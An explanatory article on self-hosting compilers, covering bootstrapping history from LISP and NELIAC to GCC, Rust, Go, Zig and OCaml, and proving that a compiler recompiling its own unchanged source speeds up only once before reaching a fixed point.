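# Self-hosting compilers and why compiling themselves speeds them up only once

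## What a compiler does, and what it means for one to compile itself

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it translates, so it can translate its own source code. Many compilers in daily use are self-hosting. GCC and Clang, the two best-known free compilers for C and C++, are written in C++, and the main compilers for Rust, Go and Haskell are each written in the language they compile. This is convenient because the maintainers need only one language and the compiler itself serves as a large test program. When programmers improve the part of such a compiler that makes programs run faster and then recompile the compiler with itself, the compiler becomes faster too, but recompiling it again changes nothing.

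A processor can run only machine code, a series of numbers that each stand for a small step, such as adding two values or fetching one from memory. People prefer to write in languages where one line may stand for dozens of these steps. The text they write is the program's source. A compiler is a program that translates the source into machine code and puts the result in a file called the binary. Users normally receive only the binary, and they don't need the compiler on their machines to run it.

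A compiler has to preserve what the program computes. Barendregt (2018), in *Gems of Corrado Böhm*, a tribute to a pioneer who designed a compiler in its own language in the early 1950s, puts this as an equation. Write ⟦p⟧ for the function that a program p computes, meaning the pairing of each possible input with its output. A translation C is then a "compiling function" if

⟦C(p)⟧ = ⟦p⟧ for every source program p.

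The equation doesn't include time or memory, so two binaries for the same source can both satisfy it even if one is ten times as fast as the other. Compiler writers rarely prove the equation for a whole compiler. *Machine structure oriented control code logic* (Bergstra and Middelburg, 2007) describes what they usually do instead, which is to accept a new compiler as correct if the programs it produces behave as they did when the old compiler produced them.

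An interpreter is the other common way to run a program. It reads the source and carries out each instruction directly, without producing a binary. The program can start without waiting to be translated, but it usually runs more slowly because the interpreter has to interpret a line again every time the program reaches it. (Barendregt uses "interpreter" a little differently, for a crude translator that replaces each statement with a fixed piece of machine code.) A compiler can examine the whole program before it produces anything, so it can improve the program as it translates.

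The part of the compiler that does the improving is the optimizer. It makes the translated program faster or smaller while preserving its behaviour. Suppose a shop's software adds tax to every item in an order:

```
for each item in the order:
    price = price * (1 + tax / 100)
```

The expression in brackets has the same value for every item, so an optimizer can move it out of the loop:

```
factor = 1 + tax / 100
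for each item in the order:
    price = price * factor
```

For an order of a million items, the first version performs a million each of divisions, additions and multiplications. The second performs a million multiplications but only one division and one addition, and it produces the same prices. Before making this change, the optimizer must check that nothing inside the loop changes the tax rate. It must also check that the calculation is safe to perform when the loop never runs. If the expression were 100 / tax, an empty order with a tax rate of zero would cause no trouble in the first version but a division by zero in the second. A modern optimizer applies many such transformations one after another, each with its own conditions.

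### Two things that "a better compiler" can mean

Compilers can be compared by compile time, which is how long they take to translate a given program, and by output quality, which is how fast the translated program runs. According to Barendregt, output quality depends only on the compiling function C, which maps each source program to a binary, while compile time depends on the particular program that computes C. Two compilers that always produce identical binaries therefore have the same output quality, even if one takes an hour for a job that the other finishes in a second.

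When Microsoft rewrote the compiler for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added checks, compiling became much faster but the compiled programs ran no faster than before. The old compiler was itself written in TypeScript. The new one is a port to the language Go that keeps the structure and logic of the original as closely as possible. Both produce ordinary JavaScript instead of machine code, and practically any code that compiled cleanly before should compile identically now, given matching settings. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) reports that the time for a full build of the code editor VS Code fell from 125.7 seconds to 10.6, and that four other large projects built between 7.7 and 8.9 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from spreading the work over several processor cores.

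Output quality can also change on its own, because much of an optimizer consists of judgement calls. One of the most important is when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to it with a copy of its body. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and often exposes further simplifications, but too much of it bloats the program and can slow it down. Finding the best set of calls to inline is intractable for large programs, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new inlining rules for LLVM, the collection of compiler components on which Clang rests, and kept the rules that gave the best measured results. The best rule for speed made the test program run 0.61% faster than LLVM's own rule, a small gain, but over a rule that had been tuned by hand for decades. A different rule, aimed at size, shrank the binary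 of a Google search application by 5.23%.

None of these changes requires a faster compiler. An inlining rule contains numbers, such as the size above which a function counts as too big to copy. Chen and colleagues turned these numbers into settings so that they could try many values without rebuilding the compiler. Comparing a function's size with 40 takes as long as comparing it with 30, but the resulting binaries may differ a good deal in speed. Compile time can also change slightly in either direction as a side effect, since more inlining leaves more code for the later steps to process. A separate check first excludes any inlining that would alter the program's behaviour, so a bad rule can make the program slow or large but not incorrect.

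### The compiler as a program like any other

Compile time and output quality are separate properties of a compiler, but when one compiler translates another, the output quality of the first affects the compile time of the second. The copy of Clang on a programmer's computer, for example, is a binary produced by some compiler. How quickly it translates a program depends on how fast that binary runs, and therefore on the output quality of the compiler that produced it.

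The effect is large enough for compiler developers to plan around. *Building the toolchain with PGO* (mstorsjo, 2025), a proposal for speeding up a set of Clang-based tools, notes that their performance depends on "how well those preexisting compilers can optimize the compiler". In the accompanying measurements, in *PGO for cross compilation*, the same version of Clang took between 13.8 and 20.5 seconds to compile the database program SQLite, depending on which compiler had built Clang and with what techniques. GCC's installation manual also recommends building GCC with itself, because the result is better tested and may perform better.

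Chen and colleagues' inlining experiment is another example of this. They needed a large, realistic program to time and chose Clang. Their 0.61% therefore measures both the quality of the code produced by a compiler with the new rule and how much faster the copy of Clang built by that compiler compiles code.

Barendregt considers an extreme case, a sophisticated compiler written in the language it compiles. A crude statement-by-statement translator first turns the compiler's source into a binary. This binary produces excellent code because it contains all the sophisticated logic, but it runs slowly because its own machine code is crude. The slow binary then compiles the same source again. The new binary contains the same logic in well-optimized machine code, so it produces excellent code quickly.

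### The tempting idea

An optimizing compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code and produce a faster compiler with the same optimizer. That faster compiler can then compile the same source again. In *Recursion, Magic*, an essay on whether a machine might improve itself in a runaway cascade, Yudkowsky (2008) rejects the hope that recompiling the optimized compiler "yet again" would produce "an even more optimized optimizing compiler".

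Optimizers speed up programs, including compilers, and self-hosting compilers routinely compile themselves, so it may seem that a compiler could keep making itself faster. The gain in each round could be small. If every round made the compiler 10% faster, it would be about 2.6 times as fast after ten rounds and more than a hundred times as fast after fifty, without any programmer having to think of anything new. The rounds would also get shorter, since a faster compiler would be doing the compiling. If the first took ten minutes, the second would take a little over nine and the third a little over eight. Any number of rounds would take less than 110 minutes in total, so on these assumptions the compiler could become arbitrarily fast in an afternoon.

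A compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once. After that, each further round on the same source produces a bit-for-bit copy of the binary that did the compiling. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond and spending the interest.

### Notation

In what follows, s is the compiler's source, including its programmers' latest improvements to the optimizer, and b with a number is a binary. If b is a compiler and p is a program's source, then b(p) is the binary that b produces from p. The sequence begins with an existing older compiler, b0, and runs as follows.

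| Symbol | What it is | How it arises | GCC's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | the compiler's source | programmers write it | the source |
| b0 | the older binary | already installed | stage 0 |
| b1 | the first binary made from s | b0(s) | stage 1 |
| b2 | the second binary made from s | b1(s) | stage 2 |
| b3 | the third binary made from s | b2(s) | stage 3 |

The older binary b0 may be a previous release of the same compiler or a different compiler, as long as it can translate the language s is written in. Bergstra and Middelburg write com for b0, com′ for s, com″ for b1 and com‴ for b2. Their compilers differ slightly in that they produce assembly code, a readable form of machine code that another program turns into the binary.

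GCC's developers expect b2 and b3 to be the same, and their build procedure checks this by comparing the files. If they are the same, b3 runs no faster than b2, so the compiler does not keep getting faster each time it compiles itself, as one might expect. The source s has no number because its text is the same at every step.

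## How a compiler comes to compile itself, stage by stage

The sequence b0, b1, b2 starts with an existing compiler, b0, but a new language has none. If its designers write the first compiler in the new language, no machine can run it, because the only program that could translate it is the compiler itself. Bootstrapping solves this problem in stages, ending with a compiler that translates its own source.

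A team has to make the first binary of its compiler without an earlier one, but after that the problem is easy to overlook. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022), who rebuilt the compiler for the OCaml language without using any existing OCaml binary, describe the usual practice. The team packages a binary of a slightly older version with the source and replaces it from time to time, and anyone building the compiler uses that binary as b0.

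### Getting a first binary

The most direct way is to write the first compiler in a language that already works. LISP, which John McCarthy's group at MIT designed in the late 1950s, got its first compiler this way. Robert Brayton began it in assembly code in 1958 and had it fully working in 1961. According to Paul McJones's *Remembering Michael Levin (1940-2025)* and a companion piece on Brayton, a colleague wrote another compiler in LISP itself during those years. The group apparently dropped it, arguing that a compiler in assembly code would obviously be faster. After Brayton left MIT, his compiler proved hard to maintain.

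Timothy Hart and Michael Levin replaced it with a compiler written entirely in LISP. They didn't need an older compiler to get started, because LISP's interpreter could run any LISP program, including a compiler. *LISP 1.5 Programmers Manual* (McCarthy, 1985), a later printing of the 1962 manual, describes the steps. Hart and Levin first debugged the compiler as an ordinary LISP program, then had it compile itself. This took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090, because the interpreter was running most of the compiler for most of that time. LISP compiles one function at a time, and each compiled function replaces its interpreted definition, so the compiler turned into machine code piece by piece as it ran. Finally, they punched out the result in assembly language so that nobody would have to repeat the slow step for each new copy of the system.

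Their memo announcing the compiler is undated, but the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* puts it at about 1962. In it, they claim that no compiler had compiled itself in this way before. Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, mentions a possible rival, Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE, which also had a translation procedure written in its own language.

A compiler for a new computer can also start on an old one. The US Navy's electronics laboratory in San Diego developed NELIAC, a dialect of the scientific language ALGOL, in 1958. Programmers got it running on a military computer called the Countess by using a simplified version written in assembly code. Huskey, who took part in the work, considered the project unique because the compiler's source was always in NELIAC itself (*Machine Independence in Compiling*, 1962). To move the compiler to another computer, the programmers changed its command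 generators, the parts that choose machine instructions, and left most of the rest unchanged.

*Compilation for two computers with NELIAC* (Masterson, 1960) describes the move from the Countess to a commercial machine, the CDC 1604. The move involved three compilers that accepted essentially the same language.

| Compiler | Runs on | Produces code for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countess | Countess | the original project |
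| B | Countess | CDC 1604 | A translates the changed source |
| C | CDC 1604 | CDC 1604 | B translates the changed source |

Compiler B is a cross-compiler, which runs on one kind of machine and produces code for another. Its only purpose is to make C. The changed source is translated twice, just as s is to produce b1 and b2. The first translation produces a compiler with the new behaviour, but that compiler's own machine code still follows the old rules. The second translation applies the new behaviour to the compiler itself.

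Huskey measured the benefit in programmers' time. New computers were about to replace the old ones, and rewriting every program for each new machine would have been a huge waste. Setting up the NELIAC compiler on a new machine could still take one person six months. Moving it to the Datatron 220 also took some manual work, because that machine calculated in decimal digits and gave no access to individual bits.

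To reduce this work, Huskey proposed starting from a small subset of the language. The subset had only whole-number variables, no multiplication or division, no parentheses, and no procedures that take arguments. A compiler for such a small language can look up the machine instructions it needs in tables. Moving it to a new computer then means replacing the tables and writing two short procedures by hand, one to read a line of text and one to write a line. If the compiler is itself written in the subset, it can translate itself, as well as compilers for larger languages that are also written in the subset.

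### What a factor of 27,500 measures

Courant and colleagues combined the subset with the interpreter in a project called Camlboot, to build OCaml's compiler without the binary that comes with it. The compiler is written in OCaml, and its makers distribute it with a binary of itself. Few people can tell what such a binary contains, and it could carry a bug or even malicious code from one version to the next.

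They wrote two programs, each in about four weeks. One is an interpreter for nearly all of OCaml, written in 3,000 lines of a small subset of the language that they call MiniML. The other is a simple compiler for MiniML, written in 3,300 lines of Scheme, a relative of LISP for which other tools already existed. The simple compiler translates the interpreter, which then runs the real OCaml compiler directly from its source. Run this way, the real compiler translates its own source.

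The first complete run took about 30 hours. Courant and colleagues then improved the simple compiler slightly and added a first step in which the interpreted OCaml compiler translated the interpreter itself into good machine code. That step took almost nine hours, but the faster interpreter sped up the remaining work enough to reduce the total to about 14 hours. Repeating the step would not have helped, because the same compiler would have produced the same interpreter again. Running several translations in parallel reduced the total to four hours. An ordinary build of OCaml, which starts from the supplied binary, took one minute and 42 seconds.

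They also timed the OCaml compiler translating the interpreter's source in four set-ups. Two of these used bytecode, a compact code for an imaginary machine. A small program carries out the bytecode instructions one by one.

| How the OCaml compiler runs | Time for the job | Slower than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| As machine code that it produced from its own source | 1.7 seconds | |
| As bytecode | 5.8 seconds | 3.4 times |
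| From source, through an interpreter in machine code | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1,551 times |
| From source, through an interpreter in simple bytecode | 13 hours | 5.2 times |

The three factors multiply to about 27,500. A reader who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that compiling itself had made the OCaml compiler 27,500 times as fast.

Almost all of that comes from getting rid of interpreters. The factor of 1,551 is how much slower the compiler runs when interpreted from its source than when run as bytecode. The factor of 3.4 also reflects interpretation, because another program has to interpret the bytecode. On smaller test programs, Courant and colleagues split the last factor into two parts. The interpreter ran about 2.5 times as fast in machine code as in ordinary bytecode, and about 2.2 times as fast in ordinary bytecode as in the bytecode from their simple compiler.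 Only the 2.2 comes from using a better compiler to produce the same kind of code. Courant and colleagues similarly conclude that going from interpretation to compilation matters far more than going from bad compilation to better.

Hart and Levin, in a memo that Olsen quotes, say compiled LISP functions ran about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones. McCarthy gives a range of 10 to 100 times, depending on the program. Olsen thinks the gain was so large partly because the LISP interpreter was not especially efficient.

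Compiling a program removes the interpreter's repeated work on every line. This gain comes only once, because the resulting machine code runs without the interpreter. If Hart and Levin had used their compiled compiler to compile itself again, it might have finished in around ten seconds instead of five minutes, but it would have produced the same subroutines as before, so the compiler would not have gained a second 40-fold speedup.

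### Whether a compiler has to compile itself

In 1951 Corrado Böhm completed a 50-page doctoral thesis in Zürich. It contained a programming language and its compiler, which was written in the same language. The thesis made bootstrapping possible, although Barendregt points out that it did not discuss the idea.

Once a crude statement-by-statement translator has produced a first, slow binary of such a compiler, the compiler can translate itself and then has both a short compile time and good output quality. Barendregt asks whether self-compilation is necessary to get both, and the answer is no. Suppose that somebody has written a good compiler for a language L, but in a different language, L1. Suppose also that there is a good compiler for L1, written in a simpler language, L2, and a crude translator for L2. The steps are then as follows:

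1. The crude translator translates the compiler for L1. The resulting binary is slow, but it produces excellent machine code.
2. This slow binary translates the compiler for L. The result runs on excellent machine code and also produces excellent machine code.

The compiler for L is now fast and produces fast programs, although none of these compilers has translated its own source. Böhm's arrangement is the special case in which L, L1 and L2 are the same language and the two good compilers are the same program. This saves work because there is only one language to design and one compiler to write.

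A compiler therefore becomes fast when a good optimizer works on its source, whether that optimizer belongs to the same compiler or a different one. Microsoft's TypeScript compiler used to be self-hosting, and it became much faster when Microsoft moved it to Go, which ended the self-hosting. This also bears on the old argument at MIT. A compiler written in a higher-level language benefits from any good optimizer for that language, whereas one written in assembly code is only as fast as its programmers make it by hand, and Barendregt considers it hard to optimize a compiler at that level.

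### GCC's three stages

The standard way to build GCC follows the sequence b0 to b3 exactly. It begins with whatever compiler the machine already has. The requirements for this compiler have grown, according to an older edition of GCC's installation manual. Versions before 3.4 needed only a compiler for the original 1970s form of C. Versions before 4.8 needed at most a compiler for the 1989 standard, and versions from 4.8 on needed one that could handle C++.

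In **stage 1**, the older compiler b0 translates the source s into b1. According to GCC's manual, this stage usually includes only the languages that GCC itself is written in, so a Fortran compiler, for example, is built later. The binary b1 contains the new optimizer, but its own machine instructions were generated by b0. If b0 optimizes poorly, b1 runs slowly, but this hardly matters because b1 is used only to build its successor. This stage can also reveal whether the source accidentally uses a feature that only GCC supports, because a different compiler will fail to compile it.

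**Stage 2.** Now b1 compiles the same source into b2, this time with all the languages the user asked for. This is the first time the new optimizer has worked on its own source, so any speed the compiler gains from compiling itself comes at this stage.

**Stage 3.** b2 translates the source into b3, and the build procedure compares b3 with b2. b1 and b2 are translations of the same source, so their outputs, b2 and b3, should match. *Building GCC*, OSDev Wiki's guide for people who write operating systems, explains that a mismatch means there is a bug in a compiler. This stage adds no speed, but it tests the new compiler on a very large program, its own source.

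After the comparison, the stage 3 compiler builds the runtime libraries, which contain code that compiled programs use while they run. Each stage has its own directory, partly to keep code from the older compiler separate from code from the new one. According to OSDev Wiki, the whole procedure takes three times as long as a single build. Users who don't want the check can set the GCC build to stop after stage 2. The build files also allow for a stage 4, which the normal procedure doesn't use.

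When developers change the source, they can repeat all three stages without starting from scratch. This helps them find bugs. If a mistake in the new optimizer causes stage 1 to mistranslate the source, b2 may crash even though b1 seemed to work. The developers can then correct the mistake, rebuild stage 1 and continue from there.

The procedure generally doesn't work for a cross-compiler, because b1 produces code for a different machine, so b2 could not run on the build machine. An older GCC manual recommends first building a normal GCC for the build machine and then using it to build the cross-compiler. Compiler A was likewise used to build compiler B when NELIAC moved to the CDC 1604.

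### Each release builds the next

All three stages of GCC compile the same source. Between releases, however, the source changes, and many teams use each release of their compiler to build the next. Because each new compiler is often better than the one that built it, the compiler can appear to keep improving itself.

For example, in 2019 David Tolnay worked out how to build the Rust compiler without an existing Rust binary. He started with mrustc, a partial Rust compiler that John Hodge had written in C++. It leaves out some of Rust's strict checks on how a program uses memory, because a program that has already passed them behaves the same without them. According to Courant and colleagues, in 2022 mrustc could build version 1.39 of the official compiler, which could build 1.40, and so on up to 1.56. Each build took about three hours on a good machine, and they estimated the whole chain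 would take one or two days.

The releases are built in order because a compiler's programmers like to use new features of their language in the compiler's own source, and a much older compiler can't compile those features. People who want to build GCC from the simplest possible beginnings first use a very small C compiler to build GCC 4.7, the last version written in C, and then use that to build the later versions, which are written in C++. The Go team wrote its first compiler in C and converted it to Go for version 1.5, so building version 1.5 requires a copy of version 1.4.

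To see what each link adds, write s40 for the source of Rust 1.40 and r39 for the binary of Rust 1.39, and number the other releases in the same way. The chain is then

r40 = r39(s40), r41 = r40(s41), …, r56 = r55(s56).

A correct compiler preserves what a program computes, so for the last link

⟦r56⟧ = ⟦r55(s56)⟧ = ⟦s56⟧.

The earlier binary r55 no longer appears on the right-hand side. Which programs r56 accepts, and how well it optimizes them, depends only on s56, the source code that people wrote. Because r55 generated r56's machine instructions, it can affect how fast r56 runs, but this effect disappears when r56 compiles s56 again. If the Rust team had stopped changing the source after version 1.39, the rest of the chain would have been copies. The improvements between 1.39 and 1.56 came from 17 rounds of changes to the source.

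Camlboot tests this directly. The binary that the OCaml team distributes comes from a long line of earlier OCaml compilers. If something useful had built up in those binaries, a compiler made without them should lack it. Courant and colleagues used their slow interpreter to build the OCaml compiler from source, then had the result compile the same source again. The final binary was bit-for-bit identical to the one the OCaml team distributed with version 4.07.

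The source alone is still not enough, because building it requires a compiler that can read it. In 2022, for example, nobody had managed to build Haskell's main compiler without an existing binary. The most elaborate attempt, in 2017, got an old Haskell compiler running through an interpreter written in C, but the old compiler lacked many of the features used in the current compiler's source.

A compiler binary can also pass on something that is not in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this famous in 1983 with a malicious compiler that inserts a hidden back door whenever it compiles a new version of itself, even if the source is clean. Ordinary bugs occasionally survive in the same way. Courant and colleagues had heard of two, one in a small Scheme system and one in an early version of Caml, the predecessor of OCaml.

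## Why recompiling the same source soon changes nothing

Courant and colleagues built an OCaml compiler without any earlier OCaml binary, and it was identical to the official one, although the two came from very different chains of compilers. GCC's developers likewise expect b2 and b3 to match. A short proof based on the equation for a correct compiler, ⟦C(p)⟧ = ⟦p⟧, explains both.

### The proof

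Since s is the source of a compiler, it describes a translation, C = ⟦s⟧. Any two binaries that compute C produce the same file from the same source, even if one runs faster than the other.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- **Correct translation.** The older compiler b0 preserves the behaviour of s, and C preserves the behaviour of every program.
- **Deterministic output.** What a compiler produces depends only on the source it receives.
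- **Unchanged source.** Nobody edits s between rounds.

The steps are then as follows:

1. b0 translates s correctly, so b1 computes what s describes: ⟦b1⟧ = ⟦s⟧ = C.
2. b1 computes C, so the file it produces from s is b2 = b1(s) = C(s).
3. C preserves behaviour, so b2 also computes C: ⟦b2⟧ = ⟦C(s)⟧ = ⟦s⟧ = C.
4. b2 computes C, so b3 = b2(s) = C(s), which is the same file as b2.

Every later round repeats step 4. The binary b2 is therefore a fixed point: it reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source.

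The older compiler b0 doesn't appear in the expression C(s), so two teams that start from different older compilers should end up with the same file. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, reports that this has held for the Go compiler since version 1.21. A given Go source produces the same binaries whichever older Go compiler the build starts from, even if the chain goes back to version 1.4, the last one written in C.

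The 10% gain does not repeat at step 4. Both b1 and b2 apply the same rules to s, so they produce the same machine instructions, and b3 is no faster than b2. Although b2 finishes sooner than b1, that changes the result only if the optimizer stops at a time limit. Gains also can't accumulate from one binary to the next, because each round translates s afresh instead of optimizing the previous binary.

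### The formal version

Bergstra and Middelburg call this result the compiler fixed point. They prove it in *Machine structure oriented control code logic* for a very abstract model of a computer, which takes strings of bits, the first of which is the program that controls it, and either produces other strings of bits or runs forever. Two programs are "behaviourally equivalent" if they give the same outputs for all inputs. The model does not represent running time.

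They define the new compiler's source s as correct if the old compiler b0 and the new compiler b1 turn every source program p into behaviourally equivalent binaries, b0(p) and b1(p). (Their formulas are longer because they also include the step from assembly code to machine code.) When p is s itself, these binaries are b1 and b2, so b1 and b2 are equivalent. Equivalent programs produce the same output from the same input, so b1(s) = b2(s), which gives the fixed point b2 = b3.

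This is the test of correctness that practitioners use, and it doesn't refer to a specification of the language. If the old and new compilers have the same bug, the new one counts as correct and the sequence reaches a fixed point. A compiler can therefore reproduce itself perfectly and still translate some programs incorrectly.

### A worked example

Suppose that the old compiler takes 100 seconds to compile s, and that its own machine code is as good as the code it produces. The new compiler does 10% more work on any program because its optimizer looks for more possible optimizations, but the programs it produces run in 20% less time than those from the old compiler.

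| Compiler | Amount of work | Which optimizer chose its machine code | Time to compile s |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 100% | old | 100 seconds |
| b1 | 110% | old | 110 seconds |
| b2 | 110% | new | 88 seconds |
| b3 | 110% | new | 88 seconds |

The stage 1 compiler, b1, is slower than the old compiler because it does the additional work using machine code produced by the old optimizer. The next compiler, b2, takes 20% less time than b1 and 12% less than the old compiler.

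Because b2 applies the same rules as b1, it makes no improvements to s that b1 missed, and its output, b3, is a copy of b2. A second gain of the same size would have brought b3's compile time down to about 70 seconds, but it stays at 88. Producing b2 takes 210 seconds in all, 100 for b0's run and 110 for b1's. Producing b3 takes another 88 seconds and gives no further speedup.

Even after the one-time speedup, the new compiler can be slower than the old one. If the new compiler does a fraction w more work and its optimizer cuts running time by a fraction c, then b2 takes (1 + w)(1 − c) times as long as the old compiler. With a cut of 20%, b2 is faster than the old compiler only if the additional work stays below 25%. With 30% more work, the times for the old compiler, b1, b2 and b3 would be 100, 130, 104 and 104 seconds. Compiled programs would take 20% less time to run, but compiling them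 would take 4% longer, and rebuilding the compiler again would not change that.

The build of Zig, a language for low-level programming, follows the same pattern. Kelley's *Goodbye to the C++ Implementation of Zig* (2022) describes how the project removed its earlier compiler, 80,000 lines of C++. The build now starts with a stored compiler that outputs only C, which translates the current source into C. An ordinary C compiler then turns the result into a binary named zig2. zig2 has all the logic of the current source, but the C compiler generated its instructions. zig2 compiles the same source into zig3, which also has Zig's own optimizations, and zig3 builds zig4, which is identical to zig3.

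### When the files don't match

In practice, b2 and b3 often differ at first. Cox calls anything that can change a build's output a "relevant input", and describes it as unintentional if the developers didn't mean it to have an effect. The proof holds only if the source is the only relevant input.

The most common unintentional input, according to Cox, is the current time. Many file formats for packaging software record each file's creation time, so two otherwise identical builds differ if they happen a second apart. The Go team solved this by storing a fixed time with the source of each release and copying it into the packages. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, met the same problem with tcc, a small C compiler, and compared the files before packaging. A compiler that writes the current time into its own binary never reaches a fixed point in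 the strict sense, but it doesn't get faster either, because its instructions stay the same.

**Memory addresses.** The operating system gives a program its working memory, and the addresses can vary from one run to the next. This is harmless unless the compiler's output depends on them, for example because it lists items in address order. Wheeler cites a report that at least some versions of the Java compiler javac had this fault. The Go compiler had a related problem, because Go programs go through certain tables in random order and the compiler does some of its work in parallel. Its developers had to find each place where this affected the output and sort the items first.

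tcc's output also depended on leftover contents of memory. It stored a certain kind of number in 12 bytes but used only 10 of them, and its source never set the other two. When GCC had built tcc, the last of these bytes contained an arbitrary value, and when tcc had built itself, it contained zero. The two bytes had no effect on any calculation, but they made the files differ.

Another fault in tcc, a miscompilation, violated the assumption that the compiler translates correctly. On x86 processors, an instruction can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. To check whether a constant fits in one byte, tcc keeps only its lowest eight bits, expands them back to full length and sees whether the value is unchanged. For a negative number, the expansion has to fill the upper bits with ones. tcc 0.9.22 left out this step when it compiled that kind of comparison.

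Wheeler used GCC as b0. It translated the check correctly, so b1 chose the short form for small negative constants. But b1 contained the fault in tcc's source, so it mistranslated the check when it compiled tcc to produce b2. b2 then chose the long form, which used six bytes for an instruction that needed only three. Because b1 and b2 behaved differently, C had not preserved the behaviour of s, and step 3 of the proof failed. The long instructions had the same effect as the short ones, which is probably why the fault caused so little trouble. tcc's to-do list already mentioned the fault, but Wheeler learned this only after tracking it down.

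The Go team discovered that the compiler's source had been changing without anybody editing it. A compiler's source includes the libraries it relies on, and the first round of a Go build used the older release's libraries while the second used the new ones. One of these libraries sorts lists. It may put tied items in either order, and a new version may order them differently from the old one. The Go compiler sorts variables by how often a program uses them, and the linker, which assembles the final file, sorts data by size. Both versions of the library were correct, but they could lead to different binaries. The team now gives the older compiler a copy of the new sorting library, along with several others, so that both rounds translate the same source.

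If programmers change s on purpose, the proof starts again with a new translation C, which has its own fixed point.

### Looking for bugs with the theorem

If the assumptions hold, b2 and b3 are identical. If b2 and b3 differ, at least one assumption is false, which makes the comparison a cheap test for a large and complicated program. This is the reasoning behind the last step of GCC's build. Its manual states that the compiler should produce "the same object files regardless of how it itself was compiled". (Object files are the pieces of machine code from which the final binary is put together.)

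A mismatch doesn't show where the fault is. Suppose a bug in b0 causes b1 to make some strange but harmless choices. Then b2 contains those choices, but b3 doesn't, because b2 still computes C. A fourth round would produce a copy of b3, free of the old bug's effects. If the fault is in s, as it was in tcc, recompiling doesn't remove it. Unpatched tcc stabilized after compiling itself several times, but the stable version still had the fault.

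The test also misses many bugs. It exercises only the parts of the compiler used to compile s, so a mistake in the handling of Fortran goes undetected if the compiler's source contains no Fortran. A mistake that affects b2 and b3 in the same way also goes undetected, because the two remain identical. OSDev Wiki therefore advises running GCC's separate test suite after the comparison succeeds.

GNU Prolog, a compiler for the logic programming language Prolog, has a similar check at an earlier point in the translation. The compiler's first pass, about 3,000 lines of Prolog, turns a program into instructions for an abstract machine, and later passes written in C do the rest. The download includes the first pass already translated into these instructions, so people can install the system without already having Prolog. Diaz, Abreu and Codognet (2010), in *On the Implementation of GNU Prolog*,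 write that a new version "should hit a fixpoint", meaning that the files the compiler produces from its own source should become identical to the files it consists of. The build checks this automatically, whether the first set of files came from GNU Prolog or from another Prolog system. Because the files are readable text, a programmer can see which instructions differ. The check does not cover the later passes, which are not self-hosting.

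Go has needed the fixed point in practice since version 1.10, which introduced a cache that stores the results of earlier compilations and reuses them if none of the inputs has changed. The compiler is one of these inputs, so the build would never have converged if each rebuild had produced a slightly different compiler. The Go team now builds every release on both a Linux and a Windows machine and publishes it only if the results match bit for bit. Anyone can repeat the process. Go's public build report includes a successful rebuild of a Mac version of Go 1.25.5 that started from Go 1.22.12 and took about three minutes. The comparison leaves out Apple's required signature because outsiders don't have the secret key that produces it.

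### Proving correctness instead of assuming it

The developers of CakeML proved that their compiler preserves the behaviour of the programs it compiles, whereas most compiler developers assume this and look for evidence against it. CakeML is a programming language in the same family as OCaml, and they designed it together with a compiler they could prove correct in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The compiler removes the language's high-level features gradually, through a series of intermediate languages. According to *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019), this structure makes the verification possible.

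A proof about the translation C isn't enough, because somebody still has to turn the compiler into a binary. An unverified compiler could introduce errors at that point. *Computational Logic* (2017), a survey of the field, explains how the CakeML team avoided this:

1. They wrote the compiling algorithm as a mathematical function in HOL4. This function is C.
2. They translated the same algorithm into CakeML, which gave them the source s.
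3. They had HOL4 itself work out C(s), so that the binary came with a proof that it was the right one.

CakeML's sequence therefore has no b0 or b1. Its first binary is already C(s), which would be b2 in an ordinary build. Both halves of the assumption about correct translation have now been proved, so the binary will reproduce itself if it compiles s.

*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a compiler for Pancake, a low-level language. The compiler reuses the later stages of CakeML's compiler and follows the style of its proofs. The main theorem about the Pancake compiler is that the source program and the machine code produce exactly the same observable input and output, as long as the machine code has enough stack space, a type of working memory.

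A proof checker doesn't become more trustworthy by verifying itself. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a faulty proof checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness. If one checker verifies another, people still have to trust the first one, even when the two are the same program.

### One source with several fixed points

The proof shows that the sequence stops, but not that it has only one possible stopping point. Ken Thompson gave an example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. C programmers use a backslash followed by a letter to represent a character they can't type directly, such as `\n` for a new line. Thompson supposed that somebody wanted to add `\v` for the vertical tab, an old control character whose code is 11.

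The natural way to do this is to add a line to the part of the compiler that handles the letter after a backslash:

```
if (c == 'v') return '\v';
```

The existing compiler rejects this line, because `\v` isn't yet part of the language it accepts. The programmer therefore writes the number instead, just once:

```
if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

The existing compiler accepts this version and produces a new binary, which translates `\v` as 11. Once this binary is installed, the programmer can put the first version back into the source. The new binary translates it into machine code that returns 11, and so will every later binary, even though the number is no longer in the source. Thompson said this was as close to a learning program as he had seen.

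Suppose the programmer had mistyped the number as 12. After the programmer restored the first version, the source would have been identical to the original, but the binary would have translated `\v` as 12, and so would every later compiler binary built with it. One source therefore has at least two fixed points, and the history of the binary determines which one the compiler reaches.

This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that s has one definite meaning and that b0 translates it accordingly. Taken alone, the line with `\v` defines `\v` only as whatever `\v` already stands for, so any number satisfies it. The correct number comes from the standard table of character codes. The compiler with 12 is wrong by that table, but under Bergstra and Middelburg's definition it would pass as a correct successor to an older compiler with the same error.

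Developers regularly deal with less mysterious leftovers. The compiler binaries that come with OCaml's source call some built-in operations by name. *Bootstrapping the compiler*, a guide for OCaml's developers, explains how to rename one. The developer changes the name throughout the source but keeps a small piece of code under the old name, then rebuilds the compiler. The developer can delete the old name and replace the stored binaries only after this rebuild. A test script makes similar changes to check that the procedure still works.

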